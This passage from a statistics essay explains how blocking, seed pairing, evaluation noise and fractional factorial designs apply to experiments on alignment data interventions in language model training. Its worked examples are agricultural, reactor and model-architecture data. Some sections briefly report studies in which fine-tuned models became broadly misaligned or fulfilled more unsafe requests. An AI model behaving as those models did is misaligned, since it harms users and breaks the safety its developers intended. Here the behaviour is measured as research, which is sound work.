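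The 31.1 slightly overstates what blocking achieved. The layout balances every fertiliser against the blocks, so when an analyst ignores the blocks, all the variation between them goes into the residual. If the experimenters had scattered the 24 treatments over the whole field at random, some of that variation would have gone into the fertiliser comparisons. Yates's method estimates the error for such a trial by spreading the variation over all 23 comparisons, which gives (5 × 68.66 + 18 × 15.44)/23 = 27.0, where 68.66 is the 343.30 for blocks divided by five. A fully randomised trial would have needed about 27.0/15.4 = 1.75 times as many plots, or 42 instead of 24, for the same precision.

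Blocking usually helps less than this. Yates applied the same calculation to the randomised block experiments of 1932 and 1933 and found that scattering the plots would have reduced efficiency by about a quarter on average. Using confounding to make the blocks smaller raised efficiency by more than 25% in about half of 66 experiments and more than doubled it in fewer than one in ten. In about a third, there was little or no gain.

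The trial also illustrates Yates's case for varying fertilisers together. Nitrogen added 8.0 pounds per plot without potash and 3.3 pounds with it. An experimenter who tested nitrogen only on land that already had potash would have concluded that nitrogen had little effect. The interaction, −2.35 pounds, is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, so Yates recommends using the average response unless other trials show the same pattern.

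### Using a seed as a block

In training, a block can be anything several runs share that affects their results, such as a cluster of chips, a software version or a checkpoint. The simplest block is the seed. Some of the random variation from starting weights and data order may affect two runs with the same seed equally, and so cancel when the team subtracts one result from the other.

The benefit depends on the correlation ρ (rho) between the results of two runs that share a seed but differ in their interventions. Suppose each result has variance σ². The variance of the difference between two results is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, and the covariance is ρσ². One pair therefore has variance 2σ² − 2ρσ², and for the average over *n* seeds

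variance of a paired difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n.

With unrelated seeds, ρ is zero and the variance is 2σ²/n. Pairing therefore reduces the number of runs needed for the same precision by the fraction ρ. Every ten unpaired runs can be replaced by one paired run if ρ is 0.9, or by eight if ρ is 0.2. In a balanced factorial design where each effect is balanced within every seed, the variance of a main effect also falls by the fraction ρ, from 4σ²/N to 4σ²(1 − ρ)/N.

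Setting the same seed in two configuration files does not guarantee a useful ρ, because an alignment data intervention often changes the order in which the model sees the other documents. Shuffling a million documents and shuffling 900,000 with the same seed will produce unrelated orders. Tice and colleagues removed some documents and repeated others, so a shared seed alone would not have kept the rest in the same positions. If data order alone generally causes nearly as much spread as data order and starting weights together, as in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, two runs that share only their starting weights have a ρ close to zero.

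The problem is worse for interventions in midtraining or fine-tuning. The model starts from a checkpoint, so there may be no random starting weights for a seed to fix, and the data order is the main thing a pair of runs could share. A team can preserve much of the order by shuffling once, saving the list, and replacing neutral documents with new ones of similar length, so that every other document stays in place. This also keeps the total number of tokens constant, but the neutral documents become part of the comparison.

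### An estimate of ρ from ninety runs

The value of ρ for alignment data interventions is unknown, but one set of small pretraining runs allows a rough estimate for other kinds of change. In *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, Chavarro Polania (2026) trained six versions of a small language model for 2, 5 and 10 minutes, each with the same five seeds, for 90 runs in total. The outcome was the model's prediction error on held-out text, in bits per byte. The seed accounted for 0.0044 of the total variation and the residual for 0.0118. Training time, the version of the model and the interaction between them accounted for nearly all the rest.

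The seed's share of the total looks negligible because most of the total comes from large differences between versions and training times, which the experimenter wants to measure. For pairing, the seed should instead be compared with the residual, which takes four steps.

1. Five seeds allow four independent comparisons, so the seed's mean square is 0.0044/4 = 0.00110.
2. The 18 combinations of version and time use 17 of the 89 comparisons among 90 runs, and the seeds use four. That leaves 68, so the residual mean square is 0.0118/68 = 0.000174.
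3. Each seed's average covers 18 runs. The part of the variance that runs with the same seed share is therefore (0.00110 − 0.000174)/18 = 0.000051.
4. The correlation is the shared part divided by the whole: ρ = 0.000051/(0.000051 + 0.000174) = 0.23.

Pairing by seed would reduce the variance of a comparison by 23% and its standard error by 12%. The same calculation for the pea trial gives a correlation of 0.46 between plots in the same block, so blocking by soil reduced the variance about twice as much as pairing by these seeds would.

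Five seeds give only an imprecise estimate of ρ, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.74 under the usual assumptions, including a normal distribution. Chavarro Polania presents the shares as descriptive summaries and does not calculate ρ from them. Calculating ρ from the shares also assumes that a seed shifts all 18 combinations by the same amount and that the residual variance is the same in each. The second assumption looks badly wrong. In a larger set of runs from the same study, again with five seeds each, the published confidence intervals imply that the standard deviation across seeds at 5 minutes was 0.003 bits per byte for one of the best versions and 0.052 for the worst. A few unstable versions may therefore dominate both the seed's share and the residual. Each seed also includes runs of the same version at three training times, which may resemble one another more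 than runs of different versions do. That would make 0.23 too high for comparing versions.

The versions differed in features such as depth, width and batch size. Changing the width changes the number of weights, so versions of different widths couldn't start from exactly the same weights, even with the same seed. A data intervention doesn't change the architecture, which should raise ρ, but it may change the data order, which should lower ρ. In the same study, Chavarro Polania repeated six versions for 10 minutes with the original seed, and the two results for each version had a standard deviation of at most 0.0007. Across different seeds, the best version had a standard deviation of 0.0025 and the worst version 0.0137. So repeating an unchanged recipe with the same seed gives nearly the same result, but much of that agreement apparently disappears when the recipe changes.

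With a modest ρ and few seeds, pairing may not shorten the confidence interval. When two recipes are compared on three seeds each, an unpaired analysis has four degrees of freedom for estimating the error and a paired analysis has only two. This raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.78 to 4.30, so pairing needs a ρ of about 0.58 to compensate. With ten seeds each, it needs only about 0.14. The problem is smaller in factorial designs, because every combination helps to estimate the error. In the pea trial, blocking raised the multiplier only from 2.11 to 2.18.

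### Why one seed is not the best block

Land limits the size of a field block, but a team can use one seed for as many runs as it likes. Giving every run the same seed would be the best plan if seeds only shifted every result up or down by a constant, because the shift would cancel when runs are compared. It is not a safe plan if the seed also changes the size of an intervention's effect. For example, training on documents about well-behaved AIs might lower the misalignment rate by 20 points with one seed and 10 with another. A team that used only the first seed would measure a 20-point drop and couldn't tell from its data that the effect depends on the seed.

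Yates discusses the equivalent objection, that a fertiliser might work better in some blocks than in others. Comparing the average effect with its variation from block to block tests whether the effect holds over the whole field or depended on a lucky choice of blocks. This requires more than one block or, in training, more than one seed. Yates found little reason to worry about this within a single field. Of 19 tests on trials at Rothamsted and its associated centres, only one showed a significant difference in response, about what chance would produce. However, responses to fertiliser were well known to vary greatly between farms.

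Seeds may be like blocks in one field, while different models, machines and training pipelines are more like different farms. Chavarro Polania's ranking of recipes partly changed when the runs moved to another machine. A team that wants its result to apply to other pipelines therefore needs to try other pipelines, rather than just run more seeds on one model.

The pea layout is a compromise for teams with little compute. With three interventions and eight runs, a team can use one seed for the four combinations with an even number of interventions and another seed for the four with an odd number. Any constant difference between the seeds then cancels out of the main effects and two-way interactions, and the team gives up only the estimate of the three-way interaction. Two seeds still give a very poor estimate of how much effects vary between seeds, but they keep the result from depending on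 a single seed without adding runs.

Randomisation still matters for conditions that change during the project. If a team completes all the runs without an intervention before starting the runs with it, the effect of a software update or a new version of the grading model can be mistaken for an effect of the intervention, as differences in soil fertility could at Hoosfield. Running the combinations in random order within each block prevents this, and grading all the finished models together at the end avoids a change of grading model partway through.

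### How much results vary between seeds

Larger sets of repeated runs suggest that σ is small for broad measures of ability and larger for narrow ones. *PolyPythias* (2025), the largest public set of repeated pretraining runs, adds 45 runs to the existing Pythia family of models, for ten seeds at each of five sizes. It concludes that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. For general ability, this supports Tice and colleagues' defence of single runs. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, has also published 160-million-parameter versions that differ from the original only in their starting weights, so researchers can measure how much of the spread comes from the starting weights alone.

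Models trained with different seeds can be similar on average but still differ in details. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) finds that larger models trained with different seeds become more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never do. Models also converge faster and more reliably on common words than on rare ones. These findings are a reason for particular caution about small models and about behaviour that depends on unusual text.

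Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models with 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters on differently selected web text, using three seeds for each selection. For the models trained on one educational corpus, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.1 to 0.4 points for accuracy averaged over seven tasks, and 0.3 to 1.4 points for the average of four other tasks. So σ estimated from one group of tests can be several times too small for another, even within one set of models.

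Fine-tuned models can vary more across seeds on questions about safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two open models on harmless instruction data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and counted how many each one fulfilled. The share varied most for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes through the data, which fulfilled 0.73 of the requests with one seed and 0.82 with another. All the fine-tuned models were clearly more harmful than the originals, so one seed would have been enough to establish that fine-tuning reduced safety, but finer comparisons required more. Sampling answers more randomly made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with a single model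 could have concluded otherwise.

There is less evidence on emergent misalignment, and little of it goes beyond the two seeds used by Schreiber and Goldstein. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) uses three seeds unless it states otherwise, and reports the mean. Averaging makes the results more reliable, but another team planning an experiment would need the three separate values to estimate σ. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on one narrow dataset, hoping to push the model towards a different solution. They found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well and were better aligned in general. This suggests that the broad misalignment did not depend on one particular schedule, but it does not measure the variation between seeds.

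### Training noise and test noise

Part of the spread between seeds comes from the test itself. A model that samples its answers can give a different answer each time, and a finite test contains only some of the questions one might ask. If σ_run is the standard deviation of the models' true rates, σ_eval is the standard deviation of the score on a single answer, and *m* is the number of independent answers, the variance of one run's measured result is

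Var = σ_run² + σ_eval²/m.

For a yes-or-no score with rate *p*, σ_eval is √(p(1 − p)), which is 46 points when *p* is 30%. Only the second term shrinks as the test gets longer. The table gives the total standard deviation in points when *p* is 30%.

| Answers per model | σ_run = 1 | σ_run = 2 | σ_run = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 1,600 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
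| 6,400 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The two sources of noise are equal when *m* = σ_eval²/σ_run². This is about 130 answers for a σ_run of 4 points and 2,100 for 1 point. Once *m* is ten times that number, even unlimited further answers would reduce the total standard deviation by less than 5%. Collecting more than about 1,300 answers per model is therefore almost no help if models vary by 4 points, but up to about 20,000 can be useful if they vary by 1 point.

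The formula can also be used to roughly separate the two sources of variation in Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a range of 9 points suggests a total standard deviation of 3.9. With 440 requests and a rate near 78%, the noise from the test is at most about 2.0 points. Subtracting the variances gives a σ_run of √(3.9² − 2.0²), or about 3.3 points. This is probably higher than typical, because the case was the most variable of many. Fraser and colleagues also tested the same finished model five times, which isolates the noise from sampling answers, and found enough variation to affect a researcher's interpretation.

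Answers count as independent only if they are to different questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medical, finance and sports data, with 168 prompts and eight answers to each. The rates of misaligned answers were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. If all 1,344 answers were independent, the medical model's rate would have a standard error of 1.2 points. If all eight answers to a prompt always agreed, there would in effect be only 168 answers and the standard error would be 3.4 points. The truth lies somewhere between. Separating the variance between questions, σ_q², from the variance between answers to the same question, σ_a², makes this explicit. With *m* questions and *r* answers to each,

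Var = σ_run² + σ_q²/m + σ_a²/(mr).

Extra answers to the same prompts reduce only the last term, so 1,344 different prompts with one answer each would have been more informative than 168 with eight answers each, if someone could write that many good prompts.

Asking every model the same questions is a form of blocking. A question that provokes misbehaviour in all the models raises all their rates, so its effect largely cancels when the rates are compared. But asking the same questions cannot remove variation between training runs. The finance model's rate was 7.7 points above the medical model's. If σ_run were 4 points, that variation alone would give the difference a standard error of 5.7 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. The rates are still enough to show that all three models were misaligned, which was all the paper needed.

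The best division of a budget between runs and answers depends on their prices. If a run costs *C* and an answer costs *c*, the most precise average for a fixed total comes from

m = (σ_eval/σ_run) × √(C/c)

answers per run. Suppose σ_run is 4 points, a fine-tuning run costs $50, and generating and grading an answer costs one cent. The formula gives about 810 answers per run, for $8. For a pretraining run at Tice and colleagues' estimate of $35,000, it gives about 21,000 answers, for around $210. Answers are so cheap next to pretraining that a team may as well use every good question it has, but going from 1,300 answers to 21,000 would improve the precision by less than 5%.

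## Running half the combinations: a chemical reactor experiment and aliasing

Training a model on each of the 32 combinations of five interventions would cost $1.12 million, at Tice and colleagues' estimate of $35,000 per run. Running a balanced fraction of the combinations saves money but causes aliasing. Two effects are aliases if they produce the same pattern across the chosen runs, so we cannot tell them apart from the data.

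To see how much this matters, we can take an experiment that covered every combination, set half of the results aside, and compare the conclusions. *Statistics for Experimenters*, the textbook by Box, Hunter and Hunter, contains such an experiment on a chemical reactor. The 32 results are available as *Reactor Experiment Data* in the R package BsMD, and Rocke (2025) analyses them in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a lecture at the University of California, Davis. The outcome is the percentage of the material that reacted. The factors are feed rate (A), amount of catalyst (B), stirring speed (C), temperature (D) and concentration (E), each at a low and a high level.

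### Building the half fraction

To choose 16 of the 32 combinations, the experimenter writes out all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D as columns of −1 and +1, then multiplies the four entries in each row and uses the product as the setting of E. The table shows the result, with "−" for −1 and "+" for +1.

| A | B | C | D | E = ABCD | Reacted, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | + | 56 |
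| + | − | − | − | − | 53 |
| − | + | − | − | − | 63 |
| + | + | − | − | + | 65 |
| − | − | + | − | − | 53 |
| + | − | + | − | + | 55 |
| − | + | + | − | + | 67 |
| + | + | + | − | − | 61 |
| − | − | − | + | − | 69 |
| + | − | − | + | + | 45 |
| − | + | − | + | + | 78 |
| + | + | − | + | − | 93 |
| − | − | + | + | + | 49 |
| + | − | + | + | − | 60 |
| − | + | + | + | − | 95 |
| + | + | + | + | + | 82 |

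Because E equals ABCD in every row, the product of all five columns is always +1. Statisticians write a column of +1s as I, so I = ABCDE, which is called the defining relation of the design. Multiplying both sides by any effect gives that effect's alias. Letters that appear twice cancel, because a column of ±1s multiplied by itself is a column of +1s. For example, multiplying by A gives A = BCDE, and multiplying by BD gives BD = ACE. Each main effect is therefore aliased with a four-factor interaction, and each two-factor interaction with a three-factor one.

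We estimate the main effect of A by comparing the eight rows where A is + with the other eight. We estimate the interaction BCDE by comparing the rows where the product of B, C, D and E is + with the rest, which gives the same two groups. The comparison therefore estimates the sum of the two effects. As Woods and Lewis explain, this biases the estimate of A's main effect. The size of the bias depends on the true interactions, not on noise, so repeating the same 16 combinations with new seeds would not change it.

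*A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* (Wu, 2017) traces fractional designs and the term "aliased" to Finney's 1945 paper *The fractional replication of factorial arrangements*. Early methods of constructing these designs used abstract algebra. In 1961 Box and Hunter published the simpler method of multiplying columns, which helped make the designs popular.

### Sixteen results against thirty-two

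The next table compares the largest effects and the two remaining main effects, in percentage points. Interactions follow the halved convention.

| Effect | From 32 runs | Its alias, from 32 runs | From 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, feed rate | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| B, catalyst | 19.5 | 1.0 | 20.5 |
| C, stirring | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| D, temperature | 10.8 | 1.5 | 12.3 |
| E, concentration | −6.3 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
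| BD | 13.3 | −2.5 | 10.8 |
| DE | −11.0 | 1.5 | −9.5 |

In each row, the last figure is the sum of the two before it. The other eight two-factor interactions lie between −0.9 and 2.1 points in the full experiment and between −0.8 and 2.3 in the half. From either one, the experimenters would have concluded that catalyst, temperature and concentration matter, that temperature interacts with each of the other two, and that feed rate and stirring have almost no effect.

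Rocke asks what the other 16 runs added. They reduced the standard errors by a factor of √2 and showed that higher-order interactions were small. If all interactions among three or more factors are noise, their scatter implies a standard deviation of about 3.2 points per run. The standard error of an effect is then 1.1 points with 32 runs and 1.6 with 16. When the important effects are 6 to 20 points, that reduction in error would rarely justify doubling the number of runs.

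The half fraction can also be used to estimate σ without repeating any runs. Because A and C appear to have no effect, the 16 runs can be treated as two runs of each combination of B, D and E, and the differences within these pairs give a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A team training models could estimate run-to-run variation in the same way, as long as the interventions it ignores have no effect.

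An ablation table would have given a much worse prediction than the half fraction. With every factor low, 61% of the material reacted. Raising only the catalyst gave 63%, and raising only the temperature gave 69%, so adding the two improvements predicts 71% for raising both. Raising both actually gave 94%. The large effects estimated from the half fraction give a prediction of 95% for runs with high catalyst, high temperature and low concentration. Of the four such runs, the two outside the half fraction gave 94% and 98%.

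### Resolution

The resolution of a fractional design is the length of the shortest word in its defining relation, written as a Roman numeral. The only word in the reactor design's defining relation, ABCDE, has five letters, so the design has resolution V. In a resolution V design, no main effect or two-factor interaction is aliased with any other main effect or two-factor interaction.

A resolution IV design keeps main effects separate from two-factor interactions, but aliases at least two of those interactions with each other. For example, setting D = ABC fits four factors into eight runs. The defining relation is then I = ABCD, so AB = CD, AC = BD and AD = BC. Rocke describes an experiment of this kind on the stability of a new product. The target was a rating of 25, and the best of the eight runs reached 20. Raising the acid concentration lowered the rating by 5.75, and raising the catalyst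 concentration lowered it by 3.75. The sums of the three aliased pairs of interactions were between −0.25 and 0.75. Two large interactions can cancel to give a sum near zero, but the experimenters did not need to rule this out. They reduced both concentrations below the range they had tested, and a few more runs took the rating above 25. A design can therefore be useful even when it leaves part of the model undetermined. Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta (2024) make the same point in *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* about resolution IV designs, which identify the main effects but not the full set of two-factor interactions.

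In a resolution III design, at least one main effect is aliased with a two-factor interaction. The smallest such design has three factors in four runs, with C = AB. Each block of four in the pea trial was a half fraction of this size, and the two kinds of block together contained all eight combinations. Rosenbaum and Zubizarreta note that repeating such a half would be very unusual when the same number of runs could cover both.

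A test by the Swedish bearing maker SKF shows how running only half the combinations can mislead. Its engineers tried a new heat treatment for the inner ring (A), a different fit between the balls and the outer ring (B), and a new cage (C) in all eight combinations. Changing both A and B greatly lengthened the life of the bearing, while the cage made little difference. Suppose SKF had run only the four combinations with C = AB. The bearings lasted 19 hours with the new cage alone, 26 with the heat treatment alone, 25 with the new fit alone and 128 with all three changes, so the cage would have appeared to add (19 + 128)/2 − (26 + 25)/2 = 48 hours. In the full experiment, the cage added 7.75 hours on average and the interaction AB was 40.25 hours, which together make 48. Most of the cage's apparent effect would therefore have come from changing A and B together.

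### Two ways to choose eight reactor runs

With five factors, any balanced selection of eight runs has resolution III at best, but the experimenter can choose which interactions are aliased with main effects. The table compares two selections from the reactor data.

| Effect | All 32 runs | Eight runs, A = BD and C = DE | Eight runs, D = AC and E = AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.4 | 13.0 | 2.3 |
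| B | 19.5 | 15.5 | 19.8 |
| C | −0.6 | −13.5 | −0.3 |
| D | 10.8 | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| E | −6.3 | −2.0 | −2.8 |
| BD | 13.3 | alias of A | 16.3 |
| DE | −11.0 | alias of C | −11.3 |

The middle selection is a deliberately unlucky example. It makes feed rate and stirring look as important as catalyst and temperature, and makes concentration (E) look unimportant. Experimenters who only wanted a good setting might still have found one, because high A, B and D with low C and E gave 93%. But since E seemed not to matter, they could have set it high for some other reason, and the same setting with high E gave only 77%.

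The selection in the last column keeps BD and DE separate from the main effects. BD is still aliased with CE, and DE with BC, but C has a negligible effect, so BD and DE are the more plausible explanations. An experimenter who already suspected that temperature interacted with catalyst and concentration could have chosen this design in advance. In another of Rocke's examples, chemists testing five variables in eight runs suspected one interaction and chose a design that kept it separate from the main effects. They eventually raised their yield from 77% to 84%.

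A team testing alignment data interventions faces the same choice. It may have reason to expect some pairs to interact, such as documents about a model specification and fine-tuning data that demonstrates the behavior it describes. The team should assign letters to its interventions with those pairs in mind, because software that lists a standard design doesn't account for which interactions are likely.

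### How common interactions are

Using a small fraction of the combinations relies on three regularities that may not hold. Sparsity means only a few effects matter. Hierarchy means main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, and two-factor interactions tend to be larger than three-factor ones. Heredity means interactions occur mostly between factors that also have main effects.

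In an MIT doctoral thesis, *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, Li (2006) tested these on published data. Li collected 46 full factorial experiments with 113 measured outcomes in total, mostly from manufacturing, materials and chemical engineering. Li estimated the noise from the scatter of the smaller effects and counted an effect as active if it stood out from that noise.

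| Type of effect | Number examined | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 410 | 41% |
| Two-factor interactions | 569 | 11% |
| Three-factor interactions | 383 | 6.8% |
| Four-factor interactions | 141 | 2.8% |

(The thesis's discussion gives 7.4% and 2.2% for two- and three-factor interactions, but its counts of 63 and 26 active effects match the percentages above.)

Hierarchy holds on average, since the median main effect was about four times the median two-factor interaction, although many interactions exceeded the median main effect. Sparsity describes main effects poorly, since two-fifths of them were active, but it describes interactions better. Heredity has the strongest support. Two-factor interactions were active 33% of the time when both factors had active main effects, 4.5% when only one did and 0.48% when neither did.

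We can use these percentages to estimate the risk in a resolution III design. Suppose a main effect A has only one important alias, the interaction BD, and their shared estimate is large. Assume also that whether A is active is independent of whether BD is, and that the two do not cancel. BD then contributes to the estimate in about 1% of cases if neither B nor D has a main effect, about 10% if one does, and about 55% if both do. So the usual rule of attributing the estimate to the main effect is safe when B and D look inactive, but unreliable when both are active, as in the reactor and SKF bearing experiments.

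Resolution V has risks too. A five-factor experiment has ten three-factor interactions, and if each has a 6.8% chance of being active, about 0.7 will be active on average. In the reactor design, each active one would distort the estimate of a two-factor interaction, though usually by less than the size of a typical main effect.

These percentages may not apply directly to training runs. Li points out that researchers often run a full factorial only after a cheaper experiment has eliminated the inactive factors, which would inflate every percentage. The confidence intervals, such as 9% to 14% for two-factor interactions, are calculated as if all 569 were independent, although many come from different outcomes of the same experiment. The sample also contains no language models. Baines and colleagues measured interactions in alignment training, but their results do not fill this gap because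 they examined a pair of interventions that they expected to interact.

Heredity can also fail. Woods and Lewis cite evidence from industrial experiments that important interactions do not always involve two factors with large main effects. *Fractional Factorial Experiment Designs To Minimize Configuration Changes in Wind Tunnel Testing* (DeLoach, Cler and Graham, 2002) describes a NASA test of an aircraft's flap angle and the gap between flap and wing. Over the range tested, the interaction was larger than the main effects, although specialists had thought a substantial interaction unlikely. Increasing only the angle hardly changed the lift, and narrowing only the gap to its minimum reduced it, but doing both raised it substantially.

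Li also found that active interactions usually added to the benefit when experimenters used the main effects to raise an outcome, and reduced it when they tried to lower one. The second case matters for misalignment rates, which a developer wants to lower. A floor at zero would produce this pattern, as it did when Tice and colleagues combined filtering with aligned documents. But changing the scale does not always remove interactions. In an experiment on a clutch, taking logarithms of the outcome increased the number of active two-factor interactions from nine to twelve.

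### Settling an ambiguity afterwards

A few extra runs can often resolve a puzzling result. In the unlucky eight reactor runs, the large estimates for A and C might instead be due to the interactions BD and DE. The most useful extra run is one where the rival explanations predict very different results. With A low, B high, C high, D high and E low, the model with only main effects predicts that 69% will react, and the model in which both estimates are interactions predicts 95%. If only one of the two is an interaction, the prediction is about 82%. The actual result was 95%. One run was enough because these predictions were about 13 points apart and σ was only about 3. A team whose σ was as large as the gap would need many more runs.

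If there are many ambiguities, the experimenter can add a foldover, a second set of runs with every sign reversed. The first set estimates A + BD and the second estimates A − BD, because reversing every sign flips A but leaves the product BD unchanged. In the reactor experiment, the first eight runs give 13.0 for A and the eight reversed runs give −15.5. The average estimates A as −1.3, close to the −1.4 from all 32 runs, and half the difference estimates BD as 14.3, close to the full experiment's 13.3. For C, the two estimates are −13.5 and 8.5, which give −2.5 for the main effect and −11.0 for DE. Any constant difference between the two batches (a block effect), such as one caused by a software update, cancels out of these estimates.

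An eight-run design plus its foldover takes as many runs as the original half fraction, but the combined design has the defining relation I = ABCE and therefore only resolution IV. In return, the team has the option to stop after eight runs. If it is nearly certain to need all 16, it should plan them together.

In a real case from Rocke, a filtration cycle at a new chemical plant took about twice the 40 minutes it took at older plants. Engineers tested seven possible causes in eight runs. Changing the water supply, the temperature and the rate of adding caustic soda appeared to shorten the cycle by 10.9, 16.6 and 22.8 minutes, respectively. But each of these effects was aliased with the interaction of the other two factors, so any two of the factors and their interaction could have explained the results. The engineers could have changed all three and fixed the problem without knowing why.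 Instead, they ran the foldover, and the apparent effect of temperature almost disappeared. The table shows the average cycle time in minutes over the 16 runs.

| | Fast caustic soda | Slow caustic soda |
|---|---|---|
| **Reservoir water** | 68.5 | 65.4 |
| **Well water** | 78.0 | 42.6 |

Switching to well water alone made filtration slower, and adding the caustic soda slowly shortened it by only 3 minutes, but the two changes together shortened it by 26 minutes. The engineers would probably have rejected both changes if they had relied on an ablation table.

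An experimenter who suspects a single factor can reverse only that factor's signs in the second set of runs. This separates its main effect and all its two-factor interactions from the other main effects and two-factor interactions. A cyclist who had timed eight hill climbs while varying seven conditions did this for the choice of gear, which might have changed the effect of seat height. The interactions were small, so the original conclusion that only the gear and the dynamo mattered still held.

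Wu argues that some ambiguities can be resolved without new runs by replacing a main effect and an interaction with a conditional main effect, which is one factor's effect at a single level of another. In the full reactor data, the main effect of temperature is 10.8 and its interaction with concentration is −11.0. Because these are almost equal in size, we can replace both with the statement that raising the temperature adds 21.8 points at low concentration and almost nothing at high concentration. When an estimate could be either of two interactions, a main effect of similar size for one of the factors suggests which interaction is responsible. In Wu's example from a different filtration experiment, this method replaced five significant effects with three. One of the three was that the stirring rate mattered only at a low concentration of formaldehyde.

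The same reasoning would have helped with the unlucky eight reactor runs. The four large estimates are 15.5 for B, 13.0 for A, 12.5 for D and −13.5 for C. Two conditional effects would account for all of them if catalyst works mainly at high temperature and temperature works mainly at low concentration. Both are roughly true in the full data. But four separate main effects would fit the eight results at least as well, so choosing the two conditional effects depends on preferring the simpler explanation. Wu's method is a good way to decide which explanation to test next, but if a single extra run could check that explanation, it is better to do the run than to rely on the method.

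### Plackett–Burman designs

The fractions described so far have 4, 8, 16 or 32 runs, and the jump from 8 to 16 is a problem when each run uses a lot of compute. In 1946 Plackett and Burman published balanced two-level designs whose number of runs can be other multiples of four. Their 12-run design can take up to 11 factors, and with five factors it gives the precision calculated earlier for twelve balanced runs.

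In this design, each two-factor interaction partly overlaps with every main effect except those of its own two factors. The correlation is +1/3 or −1/3, and Wu calls this partial aliasing. An interaction of 12 points would move the main-effect estimate for each of the other factors up or down by 4 points. With 11 factors, 45 two-factor interactions overlap with each main effect.

Twelve of the reactor's 32 runs form such a design if the five factors take the first five columns of the version Wu prints. The estimated main effects are −10.8 for A, 14.2 for B, −4.2 for C, 8.2 for D and −3.5 for E. Feed rate (A) has almost no real effect, but its estimate is the second largest in size because the BD and DE interactions both push it down. A team that looked only at main effects would be badly misled, even though no interaction is fully aliased with any main effect.

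Because the effects overlap only partially, the 12 runs can still help an analyst identify which factors matter. They include all eight combinations of any three factors, with four of the combinations run twice. If those three are the factors that matter, the repeated runs should agree closely. The squared deviations within the repeated pairs add up to 49 for B, D and E, compared with 163 for the next best of the ten possible sets. Fitting B, D, E and their interactions gives 18.0 for B, 7.3 for D, −8.5 for E, 15.0 for BD and −11.5 for DE, close to the estimates from all 32 runs.

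Wu describes a similar recovery in real research. Metallurgists tested seven factors in 12 runs to see how they affected the life of repaired metal castings. They found that F and heat treatment mattered, but the effect of heat treatment had the wrong sign. They suspected an interaction but thought the design could not identify it. Ten years later, Hamada and Wu reanalysed the data, allowing interactions only if they involved a factor with a main effect. F and its interaction with another factor, G, explained 90% of the variation, compared with 45% for F alone. More than half of the puzzling effect of heat treatment also came from its overlap with this interaction.

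The analysis depends on few effects being active. Wu notes that with 11 factors, the number of models that combine the main effects with some of the interactions can approach a million, and several may fit 12 results equally well. The search is manageable with five interventions, but a team that expects several interactions would do better to add four runs and use the resolution V half fraction.

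## Five changes to a small language model, tested in 16 of 32 combinations

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) applied the reactor example's half fraction to language models. The five factors are published improvements to a model's architecture and optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates). The experiment shows how a resolution V design works when each trial is a training run, although none of the factors involves alignment data. The baseline model has 51 million parameters. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 combinations with two seeds each, using 300 million tokens of web text per run.

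The outcome is the loss on held-out text, which measures, in nats, how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss 0.1 nats lower means the model gives the correct token about 10% more probability on average. The table shows each switch's average effect on the loss over both seeds, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Switch | Change to the baseline | Average effect, nats |
|---|---|---|
| E | Mixture of experts: a router sends each token to 3 of 32 small networks | −0.098 |
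| M | Muon, a newer optimiser, for the weight matrices inside the layers | −0.051 |
| H | Hybrid: six of the eight attention layers, which look back over earlier tokens, give way to layers with a fixed-size memory | −0.037 |
| S | Extra normalisation, which rescales the output of each sub-layer | −0.019 |
| G | A gate on the output of each attention layer, with other layers narrowed to compensate | +0.002 |

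The selection rule is I = GMSEH, so the product of the five settings is always +1. This leaves the combinations with an odd number of switches on: five with one, ten with three, and the one with all five. To estimate the effect of a switch or of a pair, Sengupta calculates

effect = (2/16) × Σ z·y,

where y is the loss of each combination and z is the switch's setting or, for a pair, the product of the two settings. This matches the halved convention for interactions.

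The main effects differed by at most 0.004 nats between the two seeds. With both seeds, the model with all five switches on had the lowest loss of the 16, at 3.679 and 3.675.

### A gate that helped only the bare model

The 16 combinations leave out the model with every switch off, but Sengupta trained it separately for comparison. Adding the gate to this baseline lowered the loss by 0.019 nats with the first seed. That is as large as the average benefit of extra normalisation, but the gate's average effect across the 16 combinations is close to zero.

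An ablation table would have contained only the first kind of comparison. We can reconstruct that table for the first seed, because the 15 published effects and the loss of one combination are enough to calculate the other 15 losses.

| Switch | Added alone to the bare baseline | Average over combinations |
|---|---|---|
| E | −0.088 | −0.096 |
| M | −0.082 | −0.049 |
| H | −0.075 | −0.037 |
| S | −0.024 | −0.019 |
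| G | −0.019 | +0.002 |
| Sum | −0.288 | −0.199 |

Turning on all five switches lowered the loss by about 0.22 nats. The ablation table overstates this gain by about a third, while the average effects understate it by about a tenth. In the ablation table, Muon also looks almost as valuable as the experts, although its average effect is only half as large as theirs. A builder relying on the table would also include a gate that has no effect on average.

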